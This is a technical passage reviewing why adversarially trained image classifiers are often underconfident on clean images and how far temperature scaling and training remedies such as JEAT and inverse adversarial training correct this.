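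The weak and strong adversaries had the same perturbation budget on each dataset, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of the budget. On CIFAR-10, the budget was 8 levels out of 255. The weak adversary took two steps of size 5 and the strong one took seven steps of size 2. Starting from the original image, either could move a colour value to the edge of the budget, but the strong one recomputed the gradient more often and could correct its direction on the way. On MNIST, the weak adversary took two steps of 0.2 and the strong one took forty of 0.01, so the total distance was also the same.

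The histograms therefore show the effect of a better search at a fixed $\varepsilon$. This fits the idea that confidence falls when the training attack succeeds more often, and that the budget is only one influence on how often it succeeds. So two downloadable models labeled "8/255" may have faced quite different attacks during training. Shafahi and colleagues did not measure calibration, so the link from smaller logits to underconfidence is inferred.

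### Comparing ℓ∞ and ℓ2 models

RobustBench also allows an indirect comparison between models trained against different norms. Most models in both of its CIFAR-10 collections are underconfident. Engstrom and colleagues' model is the best-calibrated ℓ2 model before rescaling, with an ECE of 1.41%, compared with 3.71% for the standard model. Croce and colleagues do not list it among the overconfident models. However, when Augustin and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10.1, its best temperature was 1.20, which means it was overconfident. The choice of test set can therefore change whether a model this close to calibration is classed as overconfident.

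The usual ℓ∞ budget reaches further than the usual ℓ2 budget. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of

$$\sqrt{3072}\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 1.74,$$

about three and a half times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. PGD often comes close to that length, because its ℓ∞ version moves every value by the same amount at each step and pushes many of them to the limit. Augustin and colleagues' attacks on their ℓ2 network show how much harder the longer perturbations are to resist.

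| Attack on the network trained with ℓ2 0.5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90.8% |
| ℓ2, budget 0.5 | 70.4% |
| ℓ2, budget 1.0 | 38.2% |
| ℓ∞, budget 8/255 | 30.6% |

The larger budget of ℓ∞ models may not explain why they are more underconfident, because each budget allows perturbations that the other does not. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 0.5 can change a single colour value by 127 levels, more than the ℓ∞ budget allows. Training against the two norms may suppress different features of the images, regardless of the length of the perturbations.

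The collections also differ in ways unrelated to the norm. The most robust ℓ2 model has a clean accuracy of 95.7%, higher than the standard model's 94.8%, while the highly robust ℓ∞ models are all noticeably less accurate than the standard one. Different groups also trained the models, using different losses, extra images and stopping points. The comparison is consistent with an effect of the budget, but it can't separate that effect from the effects of these other differences.

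### Why margin-maximising models are overconfident

The overconfident robust models in RobustBench are the margin-maximising models by Ding and colleagues, in both collections, and by Rony and colleagues, in the ℓ2 collection. Ordinary adversarial training uses the same perturbation budget for every image, whereas Ding and colleagues' method adapts the budget to each image and is designed to increase the smallest perturbation that would change the image's class.

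The loss suggests why this difference matters for confidence. An attack with a fixed budget pushes many images well past the boundary, where the correct class has a lower logit than a wrong one. With two classes and a deficit of $g$, the cross-entropy is

$$\log(1+e^{g}).$$

With two classes, if the correct class's logit is 2 below the other's, the cross-entropy loss is 2.13. Doubling all the logits increases the gap to 4 and the loss to 4.02. Fixed-budget training therefore penalises large logits when its attacks often succeed, which keeps confidence down.

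An attack that stops at the boundary leaves the two logits equal. The loss is then $\log 2$, or 0.69, and doubling the logits doesn't change it because the difference between them is still zero. A method that relies mostly on such perturbations removes much of the penalty on large logits, so the network can keep raising its confidence on the images it classifies correctly, much as a standard network does late in training.

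This mechanism is plausible, but the measurements described here don't isolate it. An experiment could test it by training the same network twice, changing only the stopping rule of the training attack. If the reasoning is right, the version whose attack stops at the boundary should have larger logits, even when both versions have similar robust accuracy.

### Pang's model and the size of its logits

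Pang and colleagues' model, with its ECE of 70%, is the extreme case in the other direction. Its normalisation, called a hypersphere embedding, gives the features that reach the last layer, and the weights of that layer, a length of one. Each logit is then a cosine times a constant:

$$z_k=s\cos\theta_k,$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the image's features and the weights for class $k$. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so two logits can never differ by more than $2s$. With $K$ classes, confidence can't exceed

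$$\frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-2s}}.$$

For ten classes and $s=1$, this ceiling is 45%. Reaching it would require features opposite to all nine wrong classes at once, which is impossible if the weights of the ten classes point as far apart as possible. In that case, the highest possible confidence is about 25%, for an image whose features line up perfectly with its class.

The model's estimated mean confidence of about 15% is what one would expect if $s$ were near 1. Methods of this kind normally multiply the cosines by a larger constant during training, because the loss could not otherwise become small. If the public version of the model omits that constant, most of its ECE comes from the scale of its scores and is weak evidence about the effect of adversarial training. Anyone could check the released code for the constant.

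The standard version's low confidence also suggests that the design is a cause. Grabinski and colleagues' other design with unusually low confidence was an ensemble of three pretrained ResNet-50 networks. Averaging the probabilities of several networks lowers confidence wherever they disagree. If two networks assign "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the third assigns it almost none, the average is about 0.6.

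### Soft labels and unrelated images

Some recipes explicitly train the network to be less confident. Label smoothing at level $r$ sets the true class's target probability to $1-r+r/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. *Soften to Defend* combined adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with $r=0.2$, which makes the target 0.82. A network that matched its targets exactly would have 82% confidence on every training image. The network's final clean accuracy was 84.3%, so the same confidence on test images would make it slightly underconfident, even if the attacks had no effect on confidence. A standard network with 95% accuracy and 82% confidence would be underconfident by 13 points.

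Some soft labels lower confidence less than others. *Soften to Defend* mixes the usual label with a running average of the network's own predictions. At the same mixing level, an image to which the network gives 0.6 for the true class would have a target of 0.92, and one at 0.9 would have a target of 0.98. The pull towards low confidence is weaker and applies mainly to images for which the network gives the true class a low probability. Two papers can therefore both report using soft labels when their methods have very different effects on clean confidence.

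The single ingredient with the largest effect in these experiments was training on unrelated images. Augustin and colleagues' own method, RATIO, adds images from outside the data set and trains the network to give every class the same probability on them. With the ℓ2 budget fixed at 0.5, this raised the ECE on CIFAR-10.1 from 2.0% to 25.0% and lowered the best temperature from 1.11 to 0.41. Training with attacks at that budget, instead of no attacks, had lowered the temperature only from 1.61 to 1.11.

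Attacks are not needed for this effect. A network that trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and clean unrelated ones had an ECE of 14.1%. Augustin and colleagues attribute the underconfidence to the mixture on which the networks trained. Half the training images had no correct class, so a network that can't tell the two halves apart has to hedge. Suppose that one in five training images that look like a given picture comes from the unrelated set, and that the network would otherwise be 95% sure. The best prediction is then

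$$0.8\times0.95+0.2\times0.1=0.78.$$

The ECE of a RATIO network fell from 20.0% on CIFAR-10 test images alone to 6.6% when unrelated images with random labels were mixed in, while that of the purely adversarially trained network rose from 1.1% to 24.2%. RATIO caused little underconfidence on SVHN, where house numbers are easy to tell from other pictures. These results support the general principle behind the mismatch explanation, that a network's calibration depends on the images it was trained on, although here the mismatch comes from the unrelated images rather than from attacks.

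RobustBench's ℓ2 collection includes a model that Augustin and colleagues also trained on unrelated images, so the collection's calibration reflects that training as well as the ℓ2 budget.

### Activation functions and pooling

Grabinski and colleagues compared three WideResNet-28-10 models to see how activation functions affect confidence. One was a standard model, one was adversarially trained with the common ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero, and one was a robust model by Dai and colleagues whose activation functions have adjustable parameters. Dai's model stayed highly confident in its correct predictions on both clean and attacked images, and was much less confident in its wrong ones. This is promising because underconfidence comes mostly from low confidence in correct predictions.

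A similar comparison for pooling used three models based on a small ResNet. A robust model with conventional pooling had widely varying confidence. Another that filtered out high frequencies before shrinking its feature maps was confident when right and less confident when wrong.

Each comparison rests on very few networks, and its robust models come from different research groups. Grabinski and colleagues call the basis for their own analysis of activation functions sparse. The pooling method was designed to overcome a weakness of training with single-step attacks. If the tested model was trained with such attacks, its higher confidence could come partly from a weaker adversary, as the histograms of Shafahi and colleagues would suggest.

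### When training stops

Confidence also depends on the length of training, because it rises as adversarial training goes on. In Seguin and colleagues' 200-epoch runs, the highest logit and the logit gap on training images stayed small until very late and then grew. They think this growth may be related to the overfitting that begins once the learning rate drops.

Robust accuracy usually peaks before the logits stop growing during training. Groups competing on robustness leaderboards therefore have a reason to publish an earlier checkpoint, and Croce and colleagues list early stopping among the improvements that the best entries use. This probably selects for underconfident models, since earlier checkpoints have smaller logits. It would help explain why leaderboard models look worse calibrated on clean images than networks that other researchers trained to the end.

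Early stopping doesn't always lead to severe underconfidence. Augustin and colleagues also stopped training when robust accuracy was highest, and their ℓ2 network was still well calibrated on CIFAR-10. The stopping point may matter more at the larger ℓ∞ budget, where the training images are harder to memorise, but this is a guess.

### A controlled experiment

Most public comparisons do not separate the effect of the perturbation budget from other influences. The RobustBench averages pool models that differ in budget, extra data, soft labels and stopping point, and at least one model has an unusual last layer. Grabinski and colleagues compare standard and robust networks with the same architecture, which removes the effect of Pang's design, but the two networks in each pair have different training recipes. Augustin and colleagues come closest to changing only the budget, but their CIFAR experiments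 stop at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

A better experiment would train one architecture, say a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with ordinary labels, no extra images and the same weight decay in every run. It would use ℓ∞ budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 out of 255. PGD would always take ten steps, with a step size proportional to the budget, so that the search is about equally thorough at each budget. Training from three random starts per budget would require 18 runs of a small network.

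The researchers should save checkpoints of each network throughout training and report results both at peak robust accuracy and at the end. For each checkpoint, they would need to measure clean accuracy, mean confidence, ECE and best temperature on held-out CIFAR-10 images, and accuracy on attacked training images. These measurements would show how far overfitting offsets the mismatch.

A second set of runs would fix the budget at 8/255 and vary the number of PGD steps from one to twenty. A third would use the ℓ2 norm, with budgets chosen to match the ℓ∞ networks' accuracy on attacked training images. If the success of the training attack determines confidence, networks with the same clean accuracy and the same accuracy on attacked training images should need about the same temperature, whatever their norm, budget or number of steps. If the temperature still varies with $\varepsilon$ when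 those accuracies are matched, the size of the perturbation has its own effect.

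## Whether temperature scaling corrects the underconfidence

Temperature scaling removes much of the underconfidence of robust models on clean images without reducing accuracy. It cannot remove all of the miscalibration because it divides all logits by the same number. It also raises confidence on attacked images, where a robust model's confidence may already have been about right.

### Choosing the temperature

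Temperature scaling requires labelled clean images that are in neither the training set nor the final test set. One runs the network on these images and uses the logits to find the best $T$, then divides the logits of every new image by that $T$ before applying softmax. This does not change the predicted classes.

Guo and colleagues choose the $T$ that makes the true labels most likely, which means minimising the cross-entropy

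$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{e^{z_{i,y_i}/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_{i,k}/T}},$$

where $z_{i,k}$ is the logit of class $k$ for image $i$ and $y_i$ is the true class. This function is convex in $1/T$, so a simple search will not get stuck in a false minimum. At the best $T$, its derivative is zero, which gives

$$\sum_i z_{i,y_i}=\sum_i\sum_k p_{i,k}(T)\,z_{i,k}.$$

The left side is the sum of the true classes' logits, and the right side is the sum expected if the network's probabilities were correct. If the left side is larger, the network is underconfident and $T$ should fall. If the network classifies every image correctly, every positive $T$ is too high, so images it has memorised cannot be used to choose a temperature.

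Croce and colleagues instead choose the $T$ with the lowest ECE. Gradient methods are unsuitable because ECE jumps whenever an image moves from one bin to another, but $T$ is a single number, so it is easy to try many values. Minimizing ECE can give a different temperature from minimizing cross-entropy, because cross-entropy depends on the probability of the true class even when the prediction is wrong, while ECE uses only the confidence in the predicted class.

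Suppose that a ten-class network's highest logit leads the other nine, which are all equal, by $d$. Its confidence after rescaling is

$$\frac{e^{d/T}}{e^{d/T}+9}.$$

| Lead $d$ | Confidence at $T=1$ | At $T=0.7$ | At $T=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

If every held-out image has a lead of 3 and the network classifies 89% of them correctly, its confidence of 69% is 20 points too low. A temperature of 0.7 calibrates the network, while 0.5 makes it overconfident by 9 points. Lowering the temperature changes mid-range confidences most. At $T=0.7$, confidence rises by 21 points for an image with a lead of 2 and by only 5 points for one with a lead of 5.

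### RobustBench models after rescaling

In the RobustBench study, the ℓ∞ models had an average ECE of 21% before temperature scaling. Rescaling greatly reduced the difference in ECE between the robust models and the standard one but did not eliminate it. Most of the ℓ2 models also remained worse calibrated than the standard model, although one, by Gowal and colleagues, had a slightly lower ECE (1.00% compared with 1.11%).

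That difference of 0.11 points is too small to matter. On 10,000 test images, a measured accuracy of about 95% has a standard error of 0.22 points.

Chance also affects the comparison in a less obvious way. Even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero on a finite test set, because the accuracy in each bin varies by chance. For a model with accuracy $a$, tested on $n$ images with $M$ bins, the expected ECE from chance alone is at most about

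$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{M\,a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

With 15 bins and 10,000 images, this is 0.7% for a model with 95% accuracy and 1.0% for one with 87%. Robust models are less accurate, so a few tenths of a point of the remaining difference could be noise.

Croce and colleagues do not mention using a separate set of images to choose $T$. If they chose it on the test images, their rescaled ECEs are slightly lower than a user would get by choosing it on other images. The standard model would have had the same advantage, so this is unlikely to explain why the robust models remained worse calibrated.

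Temperature scaling probably helped Pang's model more than any other, since its ECE was 70%. For an image with 15% confidence, close to that model's estimated average, the top logit is only 0.46 above the other nine if those are equal. Raising the confidence to 85%, the model's accuracy, requires a gap of 3.93 and therefore a temperature of about 0.12. If the public version omits a constant that should multiply its logits, temperature scaling restores that constant.

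### Temperatures chosen on separate images

Augustin and colleagues tested this more strictly, because they chose temperatures on 2,000 images and also reported ECE on the test set. The table shows five of their underconfident networks, two with plain adversarial training and three with RATIO, which also trains on unrelated images. The last column gives the ECE of the standard network for the same data set, also after rescaling.

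| Network and ℓ2 budget | $T$ | ECE before, 2,000 images | ECE after, 2,000 images | ECE after, test set | Standard network, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, adversarial training, 0.5 | 0.86 | 3.0% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training, 0.5 | 0.86 | 3.6% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, RATIO, 0.25 | 0.43 | 26.1% | 4.6% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-100, RATIO, 0.25 | 0.67 | 22.8% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
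| Restricted ImageNet, RATIO, 3.5 | 0.49 | 15.3% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

Temperature scaling corrected most of the underconfidence, even when it was severe. It reduced the CIFAR-10 RATIO network's ECE on the test images from 20.0% to 2.7%. After rescaling, the robust network still had a higher ECE than the standard one on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. These two data sets provide the cleanest evidence, because the 2,000 images used to fit the temperature for the other two came from the test set itself.

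How well temperature scaling works also depends on how closely the images used to choose the temperature match those the network will see later. The temperature chosen on the harder CIFAR-10.1 images worsened the plain adversarially trained network's calibration on the original CIFAR-10 test set.

Augustin and colleagues rescaled every network before comparing their confidences, because a network could otherwise have low confidence on unfamiliar images merely because all its logits were small. After rescaling, the mean confidence on unfamiliar images was as follows.

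| Training data | Standard | Adversarial training, 0.5 | RATIO, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62% | 56% | 34% |
| CIFAR-100 | 51% | 46% | 31% |
| SVHN | 62% | 67% | 11% |

Plain adversarial training gave only a small advantage on the two CIFAR data sets and a disadvantage on SVHN. This weakens the argument that robust networks are better because they are less confident about unfamiliar images, since Wu and colleagues compared the networks' confidence without putting them on a common scale. RATIO's confidence stayed low even at a temperature of 0.43, so it reflects a real difference in how those networks treat familiar and unfamiliar images.

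The same problem affects comparisons of how confident models are when they are wrong. Part of the advantage that Grabinski and colleagues found for robust models would disappear if each model were first scaled with its own best temperature, because a temperature below 1 also raises confidence in wrong predictions.

### What one temperature cannot repair

In the one-feature example, a single temperature corrects the underconfidence because adversarial training shrinks every logit by the same factor. Real networks can be underconfident at some confidence levels and overconfident at others, and a single temperature can't correct both.

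Suppose that half of a ten-class model's images have a lead of 2 and the other half a lead of 3, again with nine equal lower logits. The model is right on 35% of the first half and 95% of the second. Before rescaling, it is overconfident by 10 points on the first half and underconfident by 26 on the second, so its ECE is 18%. The best temperature is about 0.85, but it lowers the ECE only to about 17%, because it worsens calibration on the first half almost as much as it improves it on the second. A best temperature below 1 therefore does not guarantee that rescaling will help much.

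Calibration errors in different classes can cancel out in the ECE. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to equal numbers of cats and ships, and is right on 70% of the cats and 90% of the ships. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so the ECE is zero and a search based on ECE would leave the temperature at 1. The model's confidence would still be too high for cats and too low for ships, and no single temperature could correct both.

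Robust models may well need different temperatures for different classes. Croce and colleagues found that the robust accuracy of ℓ∞ models varies greatly between classes and is particularly low for deer. If underconfidence comes from fitting attacked images, classes that lose more accuracy under attack should need lower temperatures. Fitting a separate temperature for each predicted class could test this, though each fit would need enough held-out images.

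Temperature scaling also can't do much to separate correct predictions from wrong ones. Two images with the same logits will have the same confidence at every $T$, even if the network is right about one and wrong about the other. Rescaling can change which of two images with different logits has the higher confidence. For example, at $T=1$, an image whose top class leads a single rival by 1, with all other classes far behind, has a confidence of 0.73, and an image whose top class leads nine equal rivals by 3 has a confidence of 0.69. At $T=0.7$, these become 0.81 and 0.89, so the order reverses. Augustin and colleagues found that rescaling had only a minor effect on how well confidence separated familiar from unfamiliar images.

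### The cost under attack

If a robust model's confidence is calibrated to attacked images, correcting it for clean images will make the model overconfident under attack. For example, a temperature of 0.7 raises the confidence of a wrong prediction with a logit lead of 2 from 0.45 to 0.66.

The following invented model has accuracies close to those of Mądry and colleagues' network. Its largest logit exceeds the other nine, which are all equal, by 3 on clean images and by 2.2 on attacked images.

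| | Accuracy | Confidence, $T=1$ | Confidence, $T=0.85$ | Confidence, $T=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 89% | 69% | 79% | 89% |
| Attacked images | 50% | 50% | 60% | 72% |

No single temperature calibrates the model on both clean and attacked images. Without rescaling ($T=1$), it is calibrated under attack but underconfident by 20 points on clean images. Lowering $T$ to 0.7 calibrates it on clean images but makes it overconfident by 22 points under attack, and $T=0.85$ leaves an error of about 10 points on each.

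The training run in *Soften to Defend* showed that a real network can be well calibrated on clean images and poorly calibrated under attack, though the cause there was long training, not rescaling. To measure directly how much rescaling worsens calibration under attack, one could choose $T$ on clean images, attack the rescaled network and compare its confidence with its accuracy.

How much this matters depends on how people use the confidence. An operator who accepts every prediction above 0.6 would have rejected the wrong prediction with a lead of 2 before rescaling, but would accept it afterward. The operator could raise the threshold to match the new confidences and reject almost the same images as before, because rescaling barely changes how the images rank by confidence. Someone who reads the confidence as a probability can't make this adjustment, and has to decide whether clean or attacked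 images are more likely.

An attacker can also target the confidence itself. Obadinma and colleagues show that an attack that changes no predictions could in theory raise the ECE of a $K$-class model with accuracy $a$ to

$$(1-a)+a\left(1-\frac1K\right)=1-\frac{a}{K}.$$

The attack would make every wrong prediction fully confident and every correct one as unsure as possible. With ten classes and 87% accuracy, the ECE would be 91%. A real attack has a limited perturbation budget and would raise the ECE less. A temperature chosen beforehand still offers little protection, because if the attack makes all the logits nearly equal, they remain nearly equal after division by 0.7.

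Obadinma and colleagues' own post-hoc defence, compression scaling, uses different temperatures for different images. It divides the confidence scale into equal bins and maps each bin to a higher, narrower range. If it mapped 0.4–0.6 to 0.8–0.9, for example, a confidence of 0.5 would become 0.85. The method assumes that the classifier is usually right, so an attack does most of its harm by lowering confidence. It is a bad choice against attacks that cause wrong predictions, because it would raise confidence in those predictions too. Obadinma and colleagues conclude that the defences and recalibration methods they tested still have significant limitations against attacks on confidence.

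### Joint energy adversarial training

Changing the training could in principle do more than rescaling, because it can change which images receive high confidence. JEAT, short for joint energy adversarial training, is the method with which Zhu and colleagues compared ordinary adversarial training. It treats a classifier as a model of which images are likely as well as of which labels fit them. To do so, it defines two energies from the logits:

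$$E(x,y)=-z_y,\qquad E(x)=-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

A low energy means a high probability. The usual cross-entropy loss is $E(x,y)-E(x)$, and ordinary adversarial training uses perturbations that raise this difference. JEAT's attack raises only $E(x,y)$, which means lowering the true class's logit, and does so in one step from a random starting point. The training loss adds a second term that makes the attacked training images more likely than images the network generates.

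Zhu and colleagues judge from reliability diagrams that the resulting classifier is well calibrated on both clean images and images attacked with the fast gradient sign method. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 85.2%, compared with 94.4% for a standard network of the same architecture. It is also less robust than Mądry and colleagues' network, with 30.6% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD compared with 45.8% at the same perturbation budget and number of steps.

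It is unclear whether the energy loss caused the improvement in calibration. A network can satisfy the added term partly by raising all of an image's logits by the same amount, which leaves the confidence unchanged. Two other features of the training could have raised confidence. The training attack took only one step, and weaker attacks generally leave larger logits. JEAT also used no weight decay, while the other adversarial training methods whose settings the paper lists used between 0.0002 and 0.0005.

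The reliability diagrams compare JEAT with networks without temperature scaling. They therefore show that JEAT can avoid the underconfidence of an ordinary robust network, but not that it does so better than dividing that network's logits by a suitable $T$.

### Inverse adversarial training

*Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* addresses underconfidence directly. Its attack searches for a perturbation $\delta$ that keeps the prediction correct but makes it as unsure as possible, by minimising

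$$L_{\text{CE}}(x+\delta,\,y)+\lambda\,L_{\text{CE}}(x+\delta,\,\text{uniform}).$$

The first term favours the true class, and the second favours equal probabilities for all classes. If the attack could set the probabilities freely, the true class would receive

$$\frac{1+\lambda/K}{1+\lambda}.$$

With ten classes and the paper's choice of $\lambda=5$, this probability is 0.25, and each of the other nine classes receives 0.083. The network then trains on these images with their usual labels, which raises its confidence again. The paper also combines this method with ordinary PGD training.

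If the mismatch explanation is right, the combination should help on clean images. Suppose half the training images come from PGD and the network gets 50% of them right, while the other half come from the inverse attack and it gets nearly all of them right. A network that can't tell the two kinds apart should settle at a confidence of about 75%, which is much closer than 50% to a robust model's usual clean accuracy.

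The experiments do not test that prediction. They measure calibration under the inverse attack and under PGD, mainly with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, but not the clean ECE or clean accuracy of the trained networks. The combined method was about as robust to PGD as ordinary adversarial training and resisted the inverse attack well. The paper does not compare the combined method with temperature scaling. Two tables meant to compare the trained models contain no values, and the formula for the signed calibration score contradicts the text about which sign means overconfidence, so the results need confirmation.

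The paper's other comparisons show the same trade-off between kinds of images as temperature scaling. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which trains a network to have low confidence on perturbed images, had the best calibration score under PGD, but the inverse attack affected it more than it affected ordinary adversarial training. A network that lowers its confidence whenever it detects a perturbation will do so even when its prediction is correct.

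Obadinma and colleagues propose a related method that trains only on images altered to make the network more or less confident without changing its prediction. Unlike the inverse attack, which addresses only underconfidence, this method also addresses overconfidence.

### A temperature during training

Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, use a temperature for a different purpose. They put it into the training loss, where it changes the weights the network learns, and set it back to 1 for testing. Their version of adversarial training adds the losses on clean and attacked images but applies the temperature $\tau$ only to the clean ones:

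$$L=L_{\text{CE}}\bigl(z(x)/\tau,\,y\bigr)+L_{\text{CE}}\bigl(z(x+\delta),\,y\bigr).$$

For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, they report the following accuracies.

| Training temperature $\tau$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20 steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89.0% | 35.9% |
| 1 | 85.7% | 42.6% |
| 10 | 81.7% | 41.0% |
| 70 | 84.3% | 49.2% |

Raising the temperature from $\tau=1$ to $\tau=70$ lowers clean accuracy by 1.4 points and raises accuracy under PGD by 6.5 points. The gain may overstate the improvement in robustness. Without adversarial training, networks trained at $\tau=70$ reached 93.9% under PGD but only 35.4% under another attack, and Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this apparent robustness does not extend to attacks that target a particular wrong class. They call the adversarial training results preliminary.

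They did not measure calibration or compare the method with post-hoc temperature scaling, so any effect on underconfidence has to be inferred from the loss. On a clean image, the loss pushes up the true class's logit with a strength of

$$\frac{1-p_y(\tau)}{\tau},$$

where $p_y(\tau)$ is the probability of the true class after division by $\tau$. For a correct ten-class prediction with a lead of 3, this is 0.31 at $\tau=1$ but only 0.013 at $\tau=70$. A high training temperature therefore greatly reduces the influence of clean images unless the network is already almost certain of them. Confidence then depends more on the attacked images, which should make a robust network more underconfident on clean images, not less.

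### Comparing training remedies with rescaling

None of the three training methods has yet shown an advantage over temperature scaling on clean images.

| Method on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Standard network | Evidence on clean calibration | Temperature scaling as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEAT | 85.2% | 94.4% | Reliability diagrams; described as good | No |
| Inverse adversarial training | Not reported | Not reported | None | No |
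| Training temperature, $\tau=70$ | 84.3% | 94.3% | None | No |

A fair comparison would train the same architecture with ordinary PGD and with each remedy, using the same budget, number of attack steps and weight decay. It would then fit a separate temperature for each network on the same held-out clean images. If a remedy's advantage in clean ECE disappeared after rescaling, the remedy would have changed only the scale of the logits, which temperature scaling does without retraining. A remedy could still be worth using if its network were calibrated on both clean and attacked images without rescaling, since a single temperature generally cannot achieve both.
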